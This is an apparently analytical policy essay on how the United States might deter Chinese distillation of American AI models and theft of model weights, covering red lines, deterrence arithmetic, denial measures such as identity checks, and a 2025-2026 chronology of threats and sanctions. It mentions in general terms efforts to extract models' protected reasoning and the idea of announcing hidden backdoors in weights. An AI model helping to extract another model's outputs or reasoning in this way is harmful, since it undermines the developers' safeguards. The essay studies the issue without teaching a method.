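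Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can keep out a superpower's spies. They recommend security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release a model on principle. Going further could take years and drive away foreign researchers. They say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it. If they are right, Washington should threaten a heavier penalty for publishing stolen weights, or passing them on, than for keeping them secret.

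Weight theft might even make the stand-off safer. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that a country that could keep stealing American weights might never fall far behind, and so would have less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models.

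This is a reason to be careful about deterring theft completely when one side is close to overwhelming power, but a poor reason to let a rival take this year's models. Stolen weights also might not be enough to keep the rival level. Delaney notes that China might not have enough chips to compete even with the same models.

### How clear a line has to be

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that MAIM has no workable red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets seven conditions for deterrence:

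- a rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the line;
- the state making the threat can monitor the line;
- it can communicate the line clearly;
- it has the means to respond;
- it has the will to respond;
- the threatened cost outweighs the possible gain;
- the rival takes costs and benefits into account.

AI research is being automated gradually, so a foreign government may never see a clear moment when recursive self-improvement begins. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, whether or not its developer wanted that. Inspections would make monitoring easier, but MIRI argues that the plan is circular, because a state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections and would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

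MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. These are also reasons not to expect much from cyber disruption as a response to weight theft.

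Delaney sees a similar opening for salami tactics. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that China never had a clear occasion to act. But he also gives the opposing argument, that ambiguity can deter. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that none would ever be shot down. Mild sabotage could also show the other side where the line is before anyone does something worse.

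Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a red line, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing their own successors would plainly justify sabotage. More importantly, they deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it must be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Much of the law also relies on undefined words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and say a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be empty. They expect governments to clarify what remains unclear in continuing talks.

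Their defence fits sabotaging a project better than punishing theft. They say MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state acts to stop a threatening project and the fear of sabotage works even if nobody can prove who did it. A red line against taking technology depends on both. A national blackout is also impossible to miss, so the victim can leave the exact amount of damage undefined, whereas a victim of theft may not notice that someone has copied a file. Vague laws work partly because courts decide what they mean, but Washington and Beijing have no court that both would accept on this question.

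Thomas Schelling thought limits were easier to keep when they were conspicuous and both sides would recognise them without a long negotiation, such as a river, a coastline, or the difference between some and none. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If you allow that, he stands up, then wades, and before long you are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. The main powers in the Second World War largely kept poison gas off the battlefield. "No gas" was a simple rule, but a rule allowing a little gas would have started arguments about how much, where and against whom.

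"No copying of closed weights" is a conspicuous limit of this sort. "No distillation" is equally simple, but it would forbid ordinary engineering. "Not too much distillation" has the same problem as allowing a little gas in war, because it leaves open how much is too much.

Altman identifies four weaknesses that invite a rival to work around a red line: it can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. A rule about distillation can easily have all four weaknesses.

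- A limit of 1 million answers is arbitrary, because nothing important changes at the next answer.
- A ban on "industrial-scale" distillation is imprecise.
- A ban on false accounts is incomplete if a company can buy the same answers from someone else.
- A ban on training with the answers is unverifiable from outside the rival's data centre.

A government that replaces "industrial-scale" with "1 million answers" makes its rule more precise but also more arbitrary. Even a precise line that the rival obeys may not achieve much. Altman and Miller study how states advance their nuclear programmes while limiting the punishment for crossing red lines. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, an amount usually put at about 240 kilograms. Iran stayed below the limit by converting part of its stockpile into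 another form, while installing more centrifuges.

An AI company could respond to a limit on answers in much the same way. It might collect fewer answers but choose them better, or use the teacher only to grade its own model's work. *Salami Tactics* adds that small encroachments are more attractive when further gains are possible and the aggressor can calm fears about what it will do next. Each new American model gives a distiller something more to gain, and after each accusation the distiller can promise to check its data more carefully.

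Announcing a line publicly also carries a risk. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that the adversary can ignore the line. The government must then carry out the threat or back down publicly. Altman and Powers still don't recommend giving up red lines altogether.

A tripwire can make a threat more believable by making it harder for the government to do nothing. In slides on faits accomplis, the American research company NSI (2018) calls a clear public policy "no panacea" and suggests that tripwires are often a better tool. Its example is West Berlin during the Cold War. The Western garrison was far too small to defeat the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out.

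For AI, a rough equivalent would be a law that made sanctions automatic once officials found that a company had used stolen weights. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act partly does this, but the president can delay identifying a company or waive the sanctions, so a rival may reasonably doubt that sanctions will follow.

### One policy for officials, another for the public

Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed, largely classified internal document to guide the government's decisions, and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. The public statement would make clear that the United States will respond to serious attacks on its AI companies, without listing offences and their penalties.

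As an invented example, the public statement might say that the United States will treat the copying of a closed model's weights for a foreign government as a hostile act, and that it will impose serious costs. The internal document could then settle questions that the statement leaves open:

- how confident officials must be before they accuse a state;
- which agency decides, and how quickly;
- which sanctions come first;
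- what happens if the victim wants to keep the theft quiet.

The last question matters because private companies own the most valuable American models. A company may hold the best evidence and also have customers, investors or suppliers who would suffer from the response. Gekker and colleagues want the policy to define what companies must do and what help they can expect from the government. They say no office is responsible for extending deterrence policy to AI. They suggest that outside researchers first develop principles for graduated responses, find gaps in the government's legal powers and study how adversaries would interpret different threats. Senior officials would then have to get the departments to agree.

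Gekker and colleagues discuss weight theft, sabotage and coercion of staff as acts to deter. They mention distillation only alongside jailbreaks, in a separate proposal on technical security standards. This fits the idea that governments should punish weight theft and leave distillation mainly to engineers, although Gekker and colleagues don't argue for that division.

They acknowledge several difficulties with their proposal. A rigid public commitment could force the government into a response it no longer wants, or lead to escalation. Adversaries could also learn what to steal from a statement that American models are strategic assets, and infer that the models are vulnerable. That risk seems small for weights, since foreign intelligence services hardly need to be told that a frontier model is valuable. It is larger if the statement names a less obvious target, such as a particular kind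 of training data.

A harder objection is that a classified policy can't deter anyone who hasn't read it. If the public statement is vague, a rival will learn the real policy by watching which cases the government answers. A detailed internal document can help, because officials who have agreed on their response in advance are more likely to act consistently. But rivals can still see if the government has a long record of doing nothing.

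### What unanswered distillation costs

A calculation shows how such a record could weaken the threat against weight theft. The numbers are illustrative and on a different scale from earlier examples. Suppose the government detects half of all weight thefts, answers 80 per cent of those it detects, and imposes a penalty of 30 each time. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 30, or 12, which is more than the 10 the rival would gain from the theft, so the threat works.

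The government then puts distillation under the same red line. It detects nine cases of distillation for every weight theft, but responds to only 20 per cent of the distillation cases. Out of every ten detected cases, it responds to an average of 0.8 weight thefts and 1.8 cases of distillation, so the observed response rate falls from 80 to 26 per cent. If the rival judges the threat by that rate, the expected penalty for stealing weights falls to 0.5 × 0.26 × 30, or 3.9, well below the gain of 10. The rival then no longer believes the threat to punish weight theft, although the government is as ready to carry it out as before.

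To restore deterrence without a heavier penalty, the government would have to respond to about 65 per cent of distillation cases. A heavier penalty would be hard to justify because the government would have to threaten more for distillation than for weight theft, although the rival gains less than half as much from it. If distillation brings a gain of 4 and the rival expects the government to detect half the cases and respond to a fifth of those, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

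All this assumes that the rival treats every unanswered case as evidence about every other, and some political scientists doubt that reputations work this way. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by someone's character, and behaviour they welcome by the situation. An adversary is pleased when a state backs down, so it attributes the decision to the situation rather than to weakness. On this view, Chinese officials might think Washington ignored a distillation campaign because it wanted a trade deal that month, and draw no conclusion about how it would respond to weight theft.

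In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War. He found that leaders judged a threat mainly by the other side's present power and interests, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. A rival that judged threats this way might well believe that the United States could punish weight theft and cared enough to do so, no matter how many distillers had gone unpunished.

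Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Their statistical study of international disputes found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They also explained that studies of crises might miss this effect because other countries may leave a state with a strong reputation alone, so the crisis that would have shown the value of its reputation never happens. But their evidence comes from military disputes, and backing down from a fight over territory sends a different signal from failing to sanction a software company.

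The threat can fail even if reputation carries over only partly. Suppose the rival bases three-quarters of its estimate on how the government has treated weight theft and one-quarter on its overall record. It then expects a response rate of 66.5 per cent, and the expected penalty is 9.98, just too little to deter a theft worth 10. A small effect is enough because the original threat only narrowly deterred theft. If the penalty for stealing weights were 40 instead of 30, the threat would still work even if the rival based half its estimate on the overall record.

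The government can influence how much carries over. If it calls distillation and weight theft by the same name and threatens the same penalties for both, it encourages the rival to treat its responses to both as a single record. If it announces separate lines, it can more easily explain a weak response to distillation as a judgement about distillation alone. Mercer and Press give reasons to think separate lines could work, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give reasons not to combine them.

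### Making distillation less worthwhile

Deterrence by denial is a better main defence against distillation because it doesn't require attribution. MIRI, drawing on earlier work on deterrence, notes that credible denial is usually more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment, but may be too weak unless it nearly guarantees that an attempt will fail. That weakness is serious when the prize is world domination, but matters less when a company is deciding whether another batch of answers is worth the money.

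In another invented example, a batch of answers is worth 5 to a company and costs 1 to collect. The company expects a penalty of 1, so it comes out 3 ahead. Identity checks then raise the cost of collection to 2, and delays and missing reasoning traces reduce the answers' value to 3. The company now gains nothing, even though the expected penalty is the same and the defences have removed only part of the answers' value.

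Hendrycks and colleagues recommend identity checks to keep terrorists from using dangerous AI abilities. They would give verified researchers more freedom and put stricter safeguards on new anonymous accounts. The same system could also slow distillers, since a company that loses an account would need a new identity that passes the checks. But small businesses and people without the right documents would also have more trouble getting access, and a distiller could still turn to a less careful developer or an open-weight model.

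Denial can also help protect weights. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, which might expose a thief who used the weights. Even if the announcement were a bluff, a spy service would have to spend time searching for the backdoors. The announcement might also worry the company's honest customers.

The most complete form of denial is to stop offering the model. In June 2026 a US government directive briefly suspended access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Whatever the reason for a suspension, nobody can distil a model through an API that is switched off. But customers can't use the model either, and its developer loses income that could pay for the next one. A rival can also still train on answers it has already saved, and a spy might still steal the weights from the servers that store them.

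A suspension could make sense for a few days if a flaw were exposing hidden reasoning, but not as a permanent defence. A less disruptive measure would be to limit a new model to verified customers for its first few months, when its answers add most to what a rival can get from open-weight models. Distillers would have to wait or find a verified customer willing to help them, and some honest customers would have to wait too.

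## How the American threats over distillation have fared since DeepSeek

In January 2025 the complaint about distillation was that a customer had broken one company's terms of service. Eighteen months later, American officials were calling it theft and threatening sanctions. But as of 4 December 2026, they appear not to have sanctioned or blacklisted anyone for it.

### Eighteen months of accusations

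DeepSeek's R1 caused a stock market panic in January 2025 because it seemed to rival OpenAI's best models at a far lower cost. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. OpenAI, whose terms forbid using its models' outputs to train competing models, then said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property.

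OpenAI's terms of service allowed it to close accounts or sue. It closed accounts, but Sam Altman said in February 2025 that the company had no plans to sue DeepSeek. Because the terms were a private contract, they gave the U.S. government little reason to punish a foreign company.

That year an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the administration then held off on the listings for fear of friction with Beijing. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and distillation was not the main charge. Other companies would therefore have learned little about the risks of distilling from a listing on those grounds.

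In February 2026 OpenAI sent the House China committee a memo that focused more on concealment, alleging that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. In April Michael Kratsios's White House memorandum made "industrial-scale" distillation a concern for the whole government. He promised to help American companies defend themselves and to look at ways of holding foreign distillers to account, but announced no penalty.

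The companies were now accused of deception as well as breaking OpenAI's terms, which made the accusations a better basis for a red line. But the companies stood to lose almost the same as before.

### Taking Bessent's sentence apart

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July caused another fall in technology shares. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios had reported the day before that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials had since distanced themselves from it.

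On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The same day (23 July in some reports), Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms carried out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". This threat is the closest the United States has come to announcing a red line on distillation.

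"Covert" is the most useful word in it because it covers false names, proxies and disguised traffic, which a developer can often document from its own records, and excludes a company that buys answers openly in its own name. It is less clear whether a laboratory acts covertly when it buys from a reseller and asks no questions.

"Industrial-scale" distillation has no agreed size. In February, Anthropic used the term for a set of campaigns that included DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. By September it was attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about a thousand times as many. A company planning to collect a million answers can't tell from the phrase whether it is safe.

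Bessent may have meant the words "cross the line into IP theft" to cover all covert, industrial-scale distillation, or only some of it. If he meant only some, he was threatening to punish whoever crossed a line without saying where the line was. US Commerce Department officials seem to have taken the narrower view. In talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month, they warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft, The Straits Times reported.

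No American court has decided whether collecting a model's ordinary answers can be theft. Bessent didn't have to make his threat depend on theft, though. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The president can also declare an economic emergency and sanction foreign companies without showing that they stole anything. By making theft the condition, Bessent gave the accused companies an argument they might win.

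Bessent also threatened to use the Entity List, which he didn't control. The Treasury administers financial sanctions, but the Commerce Department runs the Entity List, and Lutnick was in charge of Commerce by then. This division of authority mattered in their later dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Bessent said the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US trade representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

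"On the table" means only that officials may consider a penalty, with no deadline and no promise to decide. Half of the threat was also out of date for Zhipu, one of the accused companies, because the Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List in January 2025, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic says Zhipu went on to distil Claude in the summer of 2026.

A vague threat can still be sensible. If Bessent had promised to sanction every company that collected a million answers, he might have had to blacklist Alibaba in the middle of trade talks, and other companies would have stopped at 900,000. But he was vague about both what was forbidden and how the United States would respond.

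His wording also can't fully explain why nothing happened to Moonshot. The government had publicly accused it of covert distillation and called this "industrial-scale" theft, as Semafor reported. By the government's own account, Moonshot had met all the conditions, yet four and a half months later it had faced no sanctions for distillation.

Despite that delay, officials may still be preparing a case against Moonshot. The sanctions in the Ding case came nine months after the jury's verdict. But a rival deciding this month whether to distil has to judge the threat by what it has seen so far.

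### China's replies

An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI and said they were open to acting on conduct that really was intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters's questions.

The offer committed China to little, because both governments can oppose theft while disagreeing about what counts as theft. The Americans could still have made use of it by giving Chinese regulators the records of one campaign that used invented customers and asking them to stop it. If the regulators had agreed, the two governments would have had the beginnings of a common rule. A refusal would have been evidence that Beijing tolerated the practice. The published account of the talks mentions no such request.

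Beijing's position hardened after the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the talk of distillation a "deliberate attack" on the progress of China's AI industry, according to CNN. China's Commerce Ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li reported.

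China had now drawn its own red line, which was as vague as Bessent's. The ministry did not say what would count as suppression or what the countermeasures would be. But China had recently shown its economic leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

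A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had in recent months asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins. This is the best sign that the American pressure worried its targets, and it also suggests that they didn't know what would bring punishment.

American officials had not clarified their position by November. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's post from July.

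### What Washington punished instead

The government did act against Chinese technology companies in this period, but on other grounds.

| Date | What the US government did | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Sanctioned five Chinese entities | Theft of trade secrets, in the Ding case |
| 15 November | Issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips | Companies getting round chip export controls |
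| 23 November | Put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List | Risk of diverting chips |

In mid-October, the newsletter *China Tech Bite* found no Entity List action over distillation and no comprehensive federal policy on it (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The November measures didn't change that.

**The chip rule.** The United States already restricted exports of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a certain amount of computing power. It also requires licences for most exports of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres that already serve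 Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.)

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

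1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives a similar figure of about 750. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres combined, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings.

This is a much better threshold than "industrial-scale". A data centre can count its chips and find out who owns its customers, and the rule anticipates attempts to evade it by splitting up the total. A limit on distillation would need a similar provision for linked accounts, but that would be harder to apply because customers can open accounts under new names in minutes, while chips are physical objects with serial numbers.

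Officials did not present the rule as a response to distillation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives its purpose as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions, and does not mention distillation. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that officials had been working on it since the summer, well before the scandal.

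The rule is indirectly connected to distillation, because in July the White House accused Moonshot of misusing Nvidia chips as well as Fable, and the rule covers the chips. It may hurt Moonshot more than a listing would have. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

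The rule has a basic fault as a punishment for distillation, though, because it applies to every company headquartered in China, including any that never sent Claude a prompt. Giving up distillation doesn't exempt a company, so the rule gives it no reason to stop. The rule might even encourage distillation, because a developer with fewer chips has more reason to use answers already produced on someone else's chips.

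Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, was one of the seven companies added to the Entity List in November. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba is the largest distiller of Claude, so the threatened penalty did fall on part of an accused company. But the Commerce Department cited the risk of chip diversion and gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would challenge the listing, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Other companies could conclude that handling chips in Singapore is dangerous, but they could not learn from the listing how the government treats distillation.

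The listing may be weak even as a chip measure. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, pointed out that the department had left out a provision it normally uses to reach chips made abroad, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips.

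### Two views in one government

The government had strong reasons not to carry out Bessent's threat. In autumn 2025 Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. Under it, the United States lowered tariffs and China paused its controls on rare earths. The two presidents met three times in 2026, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November, and planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Sanctioning a leading Chinese AI company at almost any time in the second half of the year would have disrupted preparations for one of these meetings.

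China also had more exports it could withhold. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November, and it threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Shenzhen summit was friendly but produced no breakthrough.

Some of the opposition to sanctions was American. Chen and Li, writing in Chinese state media, report that nearly 200 US start-ups urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, American companies could no longer pay for its services. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* that Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell chips in China, called the alarm over Chinese AI backwards.

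Trump described the division shortly before the Shenzhen summit. "One view is you don't want to insult China," he said, and the other was to "do what you have to do". He declined to call either view wrong, saying "We'll let you know." According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent, the secretary of state and the trade representative wanted tighter chip controls, while Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach. Bessent won the argument hours before he and Trump left for Asia.

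The Commerce Department made its reluctance unusually plain when its bureau announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign of the split between departments. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the wording unprecedented and thought such public disagreements sent China an ambiguous signal.

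Bessent took a softer line on chip exports. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that he said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. By May the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 such chips, from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, to companies with Chinese ties. The total included 75,000 for Alibaba, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Not every approval led to a sale, and Nvidia says it has stopped these shipments. Still, the government was willing to let Alibaba buy tens of thousands of powerful chips a few months before accusing it of distilling American models.

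Beijing could reasonably conclude that the president would decide any serious case based on the state of relations at the time. That makes the threat hard to believe during a truce, though it would become more believable if the truce collapsed. China might also prevent sanctions by offering something unrelated, such as rare earths, while its AI companies carry on as before. American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation, but they have not said the same about penalties for distillation.

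### Whether the threat changed anything

Most of the figures on distillation come from companies with money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with cheap Chinese models, whose popularity with American businesses could, according to SiliconANGLE, undermine the American laboratories' business models and make it harder for them to raise money. If customers believe a rival succeeded by copying, the rival looks less impressive, and the government has a reason to restrict it. Moonshot has the opposite interest, and it attributes K3's improvements to architectural changes. A government that relies on Anthropic's counts should therefore want an independent body to check the underlying records.

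Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek and Moonshot were much higher in September 2026 than in February. Public naming and the White House memorandum evidently didn't stop these companies, if Anthropic is right about who they were. How much faster they were collecting answers is harder to say, because Anthropic may also have become better at finding them:

exchanges detected = exchanges made × share detected

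If a company makes 20 million exchanges and the developer detects a tenth of them, the developer counts 2 million. If the company makes the same number again and the developer detects half, the count rises to 10 million. A fall in the count would also be hard to interpret, since frightened distillers might hide better instead of stopping.

The September figures are almost no use for judging the effect of Bessent's threat. The counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover May to July, so at most ten of those 92 days came after his post. The count for Xiaomi had ended in April. No one has published a count for the autumn to compare with them.

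Later reports suggest that distillation attempts continued. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October after reporting more industrial-scale attempts, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. One stops customers from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, VOA reported. Neither company's statement shows whether the number of attempts rose or fell after the threat.

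The clearest effect so far has come from the companies' own defences. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to The Business Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defences would affect Chinese laboratories sooner than the chip rule. The defences disrupt the training that follows pretraining, whereas a shortage of chips mainly delays the next large pretraining run.

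The report relies on one anonymous source and concerns one model, and Zhipu did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. But it fits the argument for relying mainly on denial, because Zhipu was already on the Entity List and apparently still sought American models' answers until they became harder to get.

Anthropic could help separate the effect of better safeguards from that of fear of sanctions by publishing monthly counts of each company's distillation traffic from May onwards, using the same detection method throughout. Better safeguards should reduce every distiller's traffic. Fear of sanctions should affect Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, more than Zhipu, which has less left to lose. If Alibaba's traffic fell much further than Zhipu's after 22 July, that would be some evidence that Bessent's threat had worked.
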